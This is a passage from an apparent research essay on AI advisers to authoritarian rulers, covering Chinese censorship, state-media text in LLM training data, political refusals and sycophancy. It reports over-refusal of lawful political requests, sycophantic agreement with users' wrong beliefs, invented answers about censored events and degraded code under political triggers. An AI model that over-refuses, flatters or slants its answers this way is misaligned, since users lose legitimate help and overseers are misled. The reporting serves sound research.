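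Even with Twitter posts, a model may not learn how people inside China avoid detection. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, explains that they use puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. In the 2022 protests against Covid restrictions, people held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect. Law also cites simulations in which added data did not make up for the political bias in the original data. This is compatible with Yang's result, since foreign posts can improve a model without fully removing its bias.

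Posts on foreign platforms may also become less useful once the people writing them know that censors collect them. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly instead of using coded language, which would give censors fewer examples of the code to learn from.

A government can briefly see uncensored opinion when a new subject comes up. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese social media discussion of "150 years old" and related topics rose sharply before the authorities suppressed it. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality, and the colleague never received it. An adviser could have learned something from the posts made before the suppression, but very little from what was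 left afterwards.

Censorship technology has also changed since Yang's experiment. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked 300-gigabyte dataset with 133,000 pieces of content and prompts for language models. A language model has already learned from other text, so it may need fewer examples of dissent from Chinese platforms. Yang's result may therefore overstate the problem for current systems, though censorship can also affect the text that language models learn from.

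### From finding posts to estimating opinion

Yang tested censorship, not advice, and the two tasks differ. A censor has to find individual posts. An adviser may only need to know what share of posts is hostile, and it can correct for the ones it misses if it knows how often it misses them. Let *F* be the share of posts that a model flags as hostile, *s* the share of hostile posts that it recognises, and *f* the share of other posts that it flags by mistake. Then

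true hostile share = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose 30 percent of posts about a new tax are hostile. The model correctly flags 60 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest, so it flags 18.35 percent of all posts. The formula converts this figure back to 30 percent. The model can therefore support accurate advice even though it misses too many hostile posts to be good for censorship.

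The correction fails if the model's accuracy changes without anyone noticing, as Yang's result suggests it would in a crisis. Suppose hostility rises to 45 percent, but people express it in unfamiliar ways, so the model detects only 40 percent of hostile posts. It will flag about 18.3 percent of posts, almost the same share as before. An adviser that still uses the old value of *s* will report that hostility remains at 30 percent.

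The formula also estimates the share of hostile posts, not the share of hostile people. A platform can keep a deleted post and show it to the government, so deletion needn't hide it from the ruler. Self-censorship is worse for him because there is no post to keep. He could compare the estimate with a list experiment in the same city to learn how much opinion was missing, but he would have to repeat the survey as people's fears changed.

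### Complaints that never reach the province

Chinese citizens complain publicly about local officials, and many of these complaints stay online. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, cite research showing that Weibo posts linking named officials to corruption predicted later corruption charges. But senior officials may not hear of such complaints, because in many places they rely on subordinates to collect them.

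Pan and Chen studied 2,768 leaked emails from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China. The department monitored online complaints and reported some to the province. The emails included these reports and the ones it kept for internal use, so Pan and Chen could see what it had left out. Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 complaints and passed on 590 of them, or 42 percent.

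One complaint accused a county health department of charging 98 village doctors 250 yuan each for an exam that should have been free. Another was about the smell from a garbage transfer station. The department that reported complaints to the province was less likely to pass on accusations of wrongdoing by the prefecture government, such as embezzlement or violence, than complaints about pollution or education. It also protected counties where the prefecture's leaders had been born or had worked, while accusations against other counties were more likely to reach the province.

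According to Stanford News (2018), Pan and Chen considered innocent explanations, such as officials leaving out complaints because the complaints were unreliable, hearsay or unimportant. Those explanations don't easily account for the role of personal ties. The department also had a reason to please the prefecture's leaders, who controlled its head's promotion.

The department mostly left complaints out of its reports to the province instead of deleting or falsifying them. A model that matched each report to the original posts would therefore have confirmed that the reported complaints were real. But suppose two counties each had 50 complaints about corruption, and the department passed on 40 from the first and 10 from the second, a prefecture leader's birthplace. A model at the provincial level would rate the first county as four times as corrupt. If the province then sent more inspectors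 to the first county, that could start the same kind of loop as in predictive policing.

The reports also rated the public mood. Only 20 of 643 reports between 2012 and 2014 rated it as negative, and all 20 softened the rating with phrases such as "tending toward the negative". An adviser that relied on these ratings instead of the complaints would have described the population as contented.

The province could have avoided this filter by reading the complaints itself, since most were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. But Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding the strikes mentioned in three years of Weibo posts would take one person 2,080 hours, or about a year of work. Language models can read posts much faster, so AI could let provincial governments bypass the local propaganda departments, though only on subjects that people still dare to write about.

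This evidence comes from one prefecture, and emails don't show what officials told the province by telephone. But the incentives were common. Pan and Chen compared the party ranks of prefecture and provincial leaders, which indicate how much further each could rise, in 54 prefectures. In 45 of them, the ranks followed the same pattern as in the prefecture they studied. The central government was building its own system to monitor social media, but planned to extend it only to prefectures, not to the counties and townships below them.

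### Controlling people without knowing their opinions

A ruler has less need to know what people think if he can stop them from acting on it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities do this. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of government purchases.

Local police bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, facial-recognition AI purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

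Testing whether the technology reduced later unrest was harder, because the places that bought the most AI were also the most restless. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Certain combinations of rain, thunder and other conditions made local unrest more likely on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. If AI works, such weather should lead to less unrest in places whose police have more of it. In simplified form, the equation is

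*U* = *aW* + *bS* + *c*(*W* × *S*) + local effect + quarter effect + error.

*U* is unrest, *W* is how much the weather favours unrest, and *S* is how much facial-recognition AI the police have already bought, all in standard deviations. In the basic version, *a* is 0.92 and *c* is −0.23. A one-unit increase in *W* therefore raises unrest by 0.92 when the police have an average amount of AI, but by only 0.69, a quarter less, when they have one standard deviation more. Where the police had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by at least half.

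AI purchases by public agencies outside the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect of this kind. That makes it less likely that richer or better-run places simply had both more AI and less unrest. The estimate for police purchases is fairly uncertain, however, because in two of the four main versions it is significant only at the 10 percent level, which makes chance harder to rule out than usual.

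PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that the world's most heavily surveilled population still protests, though it accepts that surveillance may suppress some dissent. Both findings can be true, because weakening a trigger's effect by a quarter still leaves plenty of unrest.

In Kuran's example, facial recognition would raise people's thresholds by making protest more dangerous. If it raised every threshold below 100 by 10 points, even the first protester would stay at home. Nobody would protest, although people's opinions of the government had not changed. An adviser that used protests to measure discontent would report that the government had become more popular.

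### False alarms and missed threats

Facial recognition works best when the police already know whom they are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI is much less reliable at finding unknown opponents among millions of people. A system built to find them gives each person a risk score, and the government must choose a cutoff above which it treats someone as a threat. Lowering the cutoff catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

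In the following invented example, a model scans a million people, 100 of whom are organising protests.

| Cutoff | Organisers found | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 60 | 40 | 5,000 | 1.2% |
| High | 30 | 70 | 500 | 5.7% |

With the low cutoff, the police have to investigate about 50,000 people or leave most of the warnings unread. If they punish people without investigating, they may create new opponents. Human reviewers can remove some false alarms, but then the system loses much of the speed that made it attractive.

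Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove this trade-off, but it could make the trade-off much less severe. If a new model found the same 60 organisers but wrongly flagged 0.005 percent of innocent people instead of 0.5 percent, it would flag about 50 innocent people instead of 5,000. Organisers could then leave their phones at home or change their language, so the improvement might not last.

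Governments can also swing between the two kinds of error, a pattern Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's zero-Covid policy. Officials enforced strict controls for nearly three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and the government abruptly lifted most restrictions on 7 December. The example fits only loosely because economic strain also contributed to the reversal, and the government changed its whole policy, not just a cutoff in its software.

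The trade-off affects advice as well as policing. An adviser could estimate the number of organisers by correcting for the model's errors, as with the hostile posts about a tax. With the medium cutoff, the formula gives the correct figure, 100. But if the model actually flags 0.6 percent of innocent people and the adviser believes it flags 0.5 percent, the estimate rises to about 1,780. The same mistake would barely change an estimate of an opinion that 30 percent of people hold. Online data are therefore much better for measuring widespread discontent than for counting a few determined opponents.

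Local officials can distort these figures too. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to suppress warnings when leaders demand stability and to inflate threats when leaders demand vigilance. In the example, a police chief who wanted to look vigilant could switch from the medium cutoff to the low one and raise the number of people flagged from about 5,000 to 50,000. An adviser that treated this number as a measure of opposition would report that opposition had grown tenfold, even though there were still only 100 organisers.

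## What language models absorb from censored and state-written text

When a language model reads posts or county reports for a ruler, its output depends on its training as well as on those texts. Politics can shape that output through the training text, through legally required tuning and filters, and through the model's tendency to agree with the user. A government can switch off a filter quickly, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from millions of newspaper articles.

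### State-written text in the training data

Research on this question began in 2021, when Yang and Roberts compared Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia. They used word embeddings, which represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, so that words that often occur together had similar lists. A researcher can then measure whether "democracy" is closer to "stability" or to "chaos". The two encyclopedias differed on democracy, freedom, equality, and people and events in Chinese history. Baidu Baike makes editors register their real names and accepts only government media as sources for some sensitive pages. It had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square.

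Today's models learn from much more than encyclopedias. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six studies to trace how state media affect these models. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a Chinese government script and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset with nearly 190 million Chinese web pages.

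About 3.1 million pages (1.64 percent) matched, 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the state's wording.

Companies rarely disclose their commercial models' training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorized. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media and checked whether the models could complete them. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

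The team later repeated the test with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. The team also told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers, so the comparison isn't exact. Larger models tend to memorise more text of every kind, so a higher completion rate doesn't show that state media make up more of their training data.

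### How the text changes a model's answers

A model could memorise propaganda without repeating the opinions in it. To test whether training on propaganda affects the opinions a model expresses, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta originally trained on relatively little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same subjects, and a third on a random selection of Chinese web pages.

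After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country, while a copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still answered that it is autocratic.

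This experiment shows that state-written text can change a model's answers, but it may exaggerate the size of the change. Waight and colleagues added the scripted articles at the end of a small model's training, while a commercial developer mixes such articles with a vast amount of other text. They acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

If Chinese state media influence commercial models too, the models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent.

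When an AI model judged the answers instead, the gap was wider for the larger models. The judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable 73 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 69 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

The final study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in that language, compared with English. This is a correlation, and English-language writing might be more hostile to those governments, but the pattern remained when Waight and colleagues used Chinese or Spanish as the comparison language. They also got similar results when they repeated the memory test, the Chinese-English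 comparison and the country study with the newest models available at publication.

These studies measure how favourable an answer is, not how accurate, so a gap between Chinese and English answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth. But it does show that a ruler may get his own publicity department's opinions back from an AI adviser, even if a foreign company built it and no censor has altered it.

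### What Chinese law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A company that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model to prevent it from recurring, and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment.

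China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a standard under which developers keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Violations of core socialist values come first on the standard's list of 31 risks.

A draft Chinese national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, prohibits developers from collecting training data from a source if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal and unhealthy". If 6 percent of a forum's posts fell into that category, developers couldn't use the other 94 percent either. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the draft of a second standard on training data treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem. China issued the final version of the second standard in April 2025.

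In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in up to 100 separate conversations each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that China had censored on social media.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The difference in wrong answers was less consistent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates of only about 8 percent.

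Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, some left out the main point, and others were invented. One reply to a question about internet censorship discussed managing the internet "in accordance with the law" but didn't mention the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. In an invented answer, a model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

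Training data alone is unlikely to explain these results. Chinese models also refused many questions in English, and the gap between the two languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, Chinese and American models behaved more alike. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one whose version predated the 2023 rules. Pan and Xu stress that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

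### Which requests the models refuse

A high refusal rate could simply mean that a model is cautious. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what triggers refusals, using 216 requests from imaginary citizens for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with little changed except the names. Some requests involved organising other people, while others only expressed an opinion. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused.

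| Request in English | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Involves organising people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expresses an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities. Organising raised the refusal rate from 24 to 54 percent even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among human censors in China, who suppress posts that could bring people together more than posts that merely criticise. A ruler has a reason to allow some criticism, because he can learn from it about corrupt officials and failing policies.

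The models are less selective. The Chinese ones refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, even though they could tell these from requests that did organise people. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of answering them, the three that always complied labelled such criticism correctly 95 percent of the time. The models may refuse too much because a developer risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by blocking a harmless one.

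Liu and colleagues argue that such a filter gives the ruler less information than older forms of censorship do. The loss is probably modest for now, since citizens can still write complaints without a chatbot, but it would grow if people came to rely on chatbots for most of their writing. Advisers would then have fewer critical posts to read, and developers would have fewer to train on. Yang's experiment with censored posts suggests that more text from the same platforms would not replace them.

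Liu and colleagues compared how models handled political requests and other harmful requests. The difference between Chinese and American models wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models, so the study doesn't show that Chinese models as a group are unusually strict about politics. How the models refuse also depends on the language. In Chinese, 23 percent of their answers to political requests avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. A test that counts only open refusals would therefore miss much of the censorship in the language that Chinese leaders use.

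### Agreement with the user

Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces this tendency to training on people's approval, and the same process could turn a ruler's adviser into a yes-man.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on seven families of models. When a user said something like "I believe the answer is X" and X was wrong, the models agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. Newer models may do better, but at that average rate, a ruler who stated ten mistaken beliefs would have had about six of them confirmed.

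Expressing doubt can have a similar effect, even if the user doesn't suggest another answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a question such as "Are you sure?" can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a new one. A ruler who questions only the forecasts he dislikes could therefore end up with mostly welcome ones, even if he never tells the model what he wants to hear.

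A model that is unsure of an answer may reasonably change it when someone objects, and *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that researchers should account for this uncertainty. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) criticizes researchers for using the term "sycophancy" inconsistently. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues for the word "complacent" instead, but cites evidence that chatbots endorse users' views more often than other people do. In online disputes about who had behaved badly, human commenters often blamed the person asking, while models tended to support them.

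How much a model defers also depends on where a claim comes from. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models give more weight to a claim if the prompt describes its source as reliable. When such a source contradicts the user, models more often side with the source. This could help a ruler, because a satellite estimate with a note about its accuracy might outweigh his mistaken opinion. But an inflated provincial report with an official seal could outweigh a correct one. The people who label the sources would have considerable influence over the advice.

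Most users have to tell a model what they think, but a model may already have learned a head of state's opinions from speeches and newspapers. His ministers also know his opinions. If five of them each ask the same model about a tax cut and mention that he supports it, he may receive five favourable reports and mistake them for independent judgements.

A ruler who can choose between AI systems may prefer the more flattering one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. An operator who makes the adviser more pleasant could also make it less reliable. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a Nature article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, whose title states that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

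Chen and colleagues made models much less sycophantic by switching off a small set of components inside them, which left their factual accuracy largely intact. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* warns that such repairs may make a model less responsive to any new information in a prompt. An adviser modified to ignore the ruler's opinions might also ignore an inspector's correction to a harvest figure.

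### Whether politics spills over into practical advice

Most of the questions in these studies are openly political, while a government would more often ask about budgets, crops or roads. Pan and Roberts both said in the interview with Truex that Chinese models perform very well in many non-political areas. The Waight study is also somewhat reassuring, because pages about football and the weather contained no more state-written text than average. But pages on every political topic, including economic and social development, had at least twice the average share.

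Politics can also affect answers to questions that don't seem political. Pan asked DeepSeek about tickets and opening times for the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Inscriptions near the wall praise Mao Zedong, and DeepSeek deleted the conversation when he came up. Roberts said that DeepSeek sometimes refused to analyse Chinese legal documents or got them wrong. Pan added that nobody knows how common such problems are.

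CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) contains one of the few measurements. The American security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code, sometimes adding irrelevant details about the customer. Without those details, 19 percent of the code had security flaws, close to the 16 percent that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent.

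CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't intend this. Political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. But CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, with about 250 answers each, so chance may have exaggerated the largest differences. If the effect is real, a government could get worse technical work for Tibet than for other regions, and the code wouldn't show why.

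### What an unfiltered version would fix

A Chinese leader doesn't have to use the same chatbot as the public. The 2023 measures cover only services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a model that a ministry uses only internally. The 2025 guidelines for government models call for filters on sensitive content, but the leadership could exempt its own adviser.

Removing the filters around a model isn't enough to get undistorted answers. A leader would need a version that the developer had saved before the political tuning. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 without external filters, and the model still refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Qwen3 models often gave false answers on censored subjects but occasionally gave correct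 ones, and that no method tried eliminated the false answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern of activity inside both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it associates with Chinese government positions.

Such a version would solve most of the problem of refusals. Even without it, a leader would usually notice a refusal and could ask someone else. But refusals may go unnoticed when software processes text in bulk. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 complaints, 100 of which are about protests, and refuses to process 60 of those. If the software skips them, the summary will show 40 protest complaints out of 940, or about 4 percent instead of 10. The summary would look complete, and only a count of the skipped complaints would reveal the gap.

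A version without political tuning would also make fewer errors about censored events. Those errors are more likely to mislead citizens and junior officials than a leader, who has his own files on the dissidents he imprisons. He is more vulnerable to errors he can't check, such as a padded harvest figure. Political tuning didn't create that figure, so removing the tuning wouldn't correct it.

A slanted answer is the most likely to mislead the leader, because the slant can come from the training text and would remain in the untuned version of the model. Every sentence in the answer may be true. If a model that learned mostly from state newspapers were asked whether farmers accept a land reform, it might describe villages that welcomed the reform and omit those that resisted. The leader would have little reason to suspect the answer, since he reads the same newspapers. He could ask again in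 English and compare the answers, but the English answer would also be incomplete if reporters could never visit the villages that resisted.

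## What happens to central decisions when the reports are false

False information does most of its harm when a government acts on it. The deadliest known case is China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid industrialization and collective farming that Mao Zedong began in 1958. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

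### Harvests that existed only on paper

Mao had attacked cautious colleagues and promoted enthusiastic ones, so local officials competed to report miraculous harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), describes how the claims grew. In June 1958 a commune in Henan reported a record wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, a claim from Qinghai was more than four times as high. A rice claim from Guangdong amounted to about 45 kilograms per square metre.

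All 22 provinces in the draft's data exaggerated their 1958 output, but by very different amounts. Shandong overstated its harvest by 308 percent, Sichuan by 100 percent and Jilin by 13 percent. If Shandong and Jilin had each harvested 10 million tonnes, Shandong would have reported about 41 million and Jilin about 11 million.

The leaders knew that officials were exaggerating. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for this and estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes. He guaranteed at least 375 million, but the actual harvest was 200 million.

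An AI adviser would have rejected the rice claim at once, but like Tan, it would have struggled to decide how much to subtract from the total because it would have had little to check the reports against. The government controlled the press and had closed the private grain markets, so prices could not rise to reveal a shortage. The national statistics bureau had no field offices of its own.

Some genuine figures did exist. Xue Muqiao, a former head of the bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real numbers in case the central government asked for them. An adviser would have needed access to those numbers, and not just to what reached Beijing, to have any chance of avoiding the error.

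### Who knew about the famine

The false figures convinced the leaders that China had too much grain. Mao proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. In 1959 output fell by 15 percent, but the state collected more grain than the year before and exported a net 4.2 million tonnes, a record for the decade.

Fan and colleagues used grain records to work out who knew that people were starving. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send away. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to give back to villages. In simplified form, the equation is

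*G* = *b*<sub>t</sub>*F* + controls + province effect + year effect + error.

*G* is the amount of grain sent away or given back, and *F* is the severity of the famine in the province. The coefficient *b*<sub>t</sub> can differ from year to year. If the central government knew where the famine was worst, it should have taken less grain from those provinces, which would make *b*<sub>t</sub> negative for grain sent away. The coefficient was negative only from 1961. But officials in the worst-hit provinces were already giving more grain back to villages in 1959, so they seem to have known by then how severe the famine was.

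The test shows what the central government did, and Fan and colleagues infer from this what it knew. They assume that it would have sent help if it had known, because peasants were the party's main supporters and Mao eventually reversed his policies. Some evidence goes against this assumption. When a few local officials reported shortages in 1959, the central government told them to find their own solutions, and it later accepted their assurances that the problem was under control. The same year, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the false harvest reports, though he didn't mention famine. Mao purged him, and local officials kept reporting high yields out of fear. The people running an AI adviser would also have learned that it was dangerous to challenge the reports.

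The draft doesn't estimate what share of the deaths false reporting caused. It puts deaths at about 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961, when nationwide relief began, so about 87 percent of these deaths came before the relief. Earlier knowledge could not have prevented all of them, since grain takes time to arrive and the leaders might have responded slowly anyway.

### Quotas that could not change

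Meng and colleagues explain a large part of the famine without false reports. They calculate that the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give each person about 2,330 calories a day, almost three times what people needed on average to survive. The famine must therefore have depended on how unevenly the food was divided. Death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per person.

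Their explanation is that the government set grain quotas before the harvest and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose it plans to leave each villager 250 kilograms of grain and take the rest, but every region's harvest is a quarter smaller than expected.

| Grain per person | More productive county | Less productive county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 300 kg |
| Quota set in advance | 150 kg | 50 kg |
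| Actual harvest | 300 kg | 225 kg |
| Grain left | 150 kg | 175 kg |

The county that grew more food has less to eat, although nobody has lied. If the government had changed the quotas after the harvest, it could have left every villager 250 kilograms. But it would then have collected only 25 kilograms from each pair of villagers (one from each county) for the cities and exports, instead of 200.

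Meng and colleagues estimate that this policy explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. They based the expected harvests on earlier production, so the estimate doesn't depend on officials' claims during the Great Leap Forward. They also cite Kung and Chen, who attribute about 16 percent of the deaths to radical local politics, which led officials to collect more grain. False reports could have made both problems worse by raising the quotas.

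Fan and colleagues disagree that the system was inherently rigid. When floods ruined harvests in 1954, the government cut the grain it collected from Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent the province 0.45 million tonnes. It also helped flooded provinces in 1956. Fan and colleagues conclude that the quotas failed to adjust in 1959 and 1960 because the central government didn't know how bad the harvests were. The two explanations may be compatible. Local officials had no reason to hide a flood, but a poor harvest in 1959 looked like a failure of Mao's policy.

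An AI adviser could have helped most with resetting the quotas. In the 1950s, weak administration and poor communications made it hard to respond to a bad harvest, but a model could recalculate every county's quota in minutes. It would have needed accurate harvest figures to set the quotas correctly, and with the inflated figures that were reported, it would have raised the quotas faster.

### A reporting system that bypassed local officials

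After SARS, China tried to solve this problem with an online disease-reporting system. It cost 730 million yuan, according to a former deputy director of the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. When a doctor entered a case, the national CDC would see it directly, instead of waiting for each level of government to pass it on. By 2013, 98 percent of medical institutions at county level and above could report this way. The average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours, according to official figures in The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020).

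The former deputy director said that the system did well with bird flu and plague, although those outbreaks were much smaller than Covid-19. China also prepared for a larger outbreak. In a national exercise in July 2019, the health authorities rehearsed their response to an acute infectious disease arriving from abroad, as the political scientist Dali Yang (2026) recounts in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*.

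In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan admitted enough patients with unexplained pneumonia to require a direct report to the national CDC, but the CDC received none. The reporting system bypassed the local government, although doctors and their managers still worked under that government. One reason for the missing reports was that the head of the hospital had to approve each one, according to The Regulatory Review. A New York Times investigation, reposted by Energy Bulletin, found that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who withheld cases because they didn't want to share bad news.

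Dali Yang says that George Gao, the head of the national CDC, learned of the outbreak from social media on 30 December. According to Good Authority, the local authorities maintain that they informed the national CDC on time, at the end of the month. Even in their account, the warning went through the local offices that the system was supposed to bypass.

An AI adviser might have done better with the social media posts that alerted Gao, or with sales of fever medicine, than with the official database. But the authorities investigated or punished doctors who shared warnings, which would have weakened the online signal too.

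By early January, laboratories in several cities had sequenced the virus, so a lack of data was no longer the main problem. Officials had closed the seafood market that they suspected was the source, but Dali Yang argues that they put too much weight on the market and too little on the possibility that the virus was spreading between people. They also failed to alert the public.

A model could have tested that assumption. Suppose four of the first ten patients had no link to the market. If each patient had a 5 percent chance of having no link when the virus came only from the market, and a 40 percent chance when it also spread between people, the data would be about 260 times as likely if it also spread between people. But if hospitals reported only the six patients with a link, the same calculation would wrongly favour the market as the only source by about 16 to 1, even though every reported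 case was genuine.

Evidence from outside Wuhan helped correct the mistake. In mid-January, visiting experts from Hong Kong and Taiwan asked pointed questions about individual cases, and Thailand and Japan detected infected travellers. Wuhan's officials couldn't suppress foreign case reports, so an AI adviser that used them would have had independent evidence, though only after the virus had left the country.

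### What rulers do with accurate information

The Soviet census of January 1937 gave Joseph Stalin an accurate figure he didn't want. He had repeatedly said that the population was growing by more than 3 million a year, according to The Moscow Times' *'39 Census Tells Extent of Purges*. Von Geldern's *The Lost Census* puts the official projection at 186.4 million people. The census counted about 162 million, although von Geldern's figures imply a count closer to 156 million. Either total would have shown that Stalin's claim was false and pointed to millions of missing people, many of them victims of famine.

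The government kept the results secret for about half a century. Three successive heads of the statistical administration were executed between 1937 and 1939, and many other statisticians were arrested, according to *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*. In February 1939 the agency told Stalin that a new census had found 167.3 million people, according to Statmuseum's *Censuses on the brink of the War*. A month later he announced a population of 170 million, and the official result was 170.6 million.

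The suppression and the killings are well established. It is less clear what Stalin privately believed, or how much of the 1939 total was invented. But he had seen a lower figure before he announced the higher one, so better information alone would not have changed what he said. An AI adviser trained on the published census would have learned the false total.

Rulers sometimes look for bad news. In October 1960 Mao learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died. He sent senior colleagues to investigate different regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and discovered how false the harvest reports had been. The government then cut grain collection, imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in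 1961 and sent millions of workers back to the countryside.

Fan and colleagues think Mao may have used his guards because he didn't trust his colleagues to tell him the truth. An AI adviser could have helped him by picking villages at random, since local officials had staged many of the leaders' earlier tours. But by the time the guards went home, most of the famine's victims had already died.

### The anti-corruption system that officials switched off

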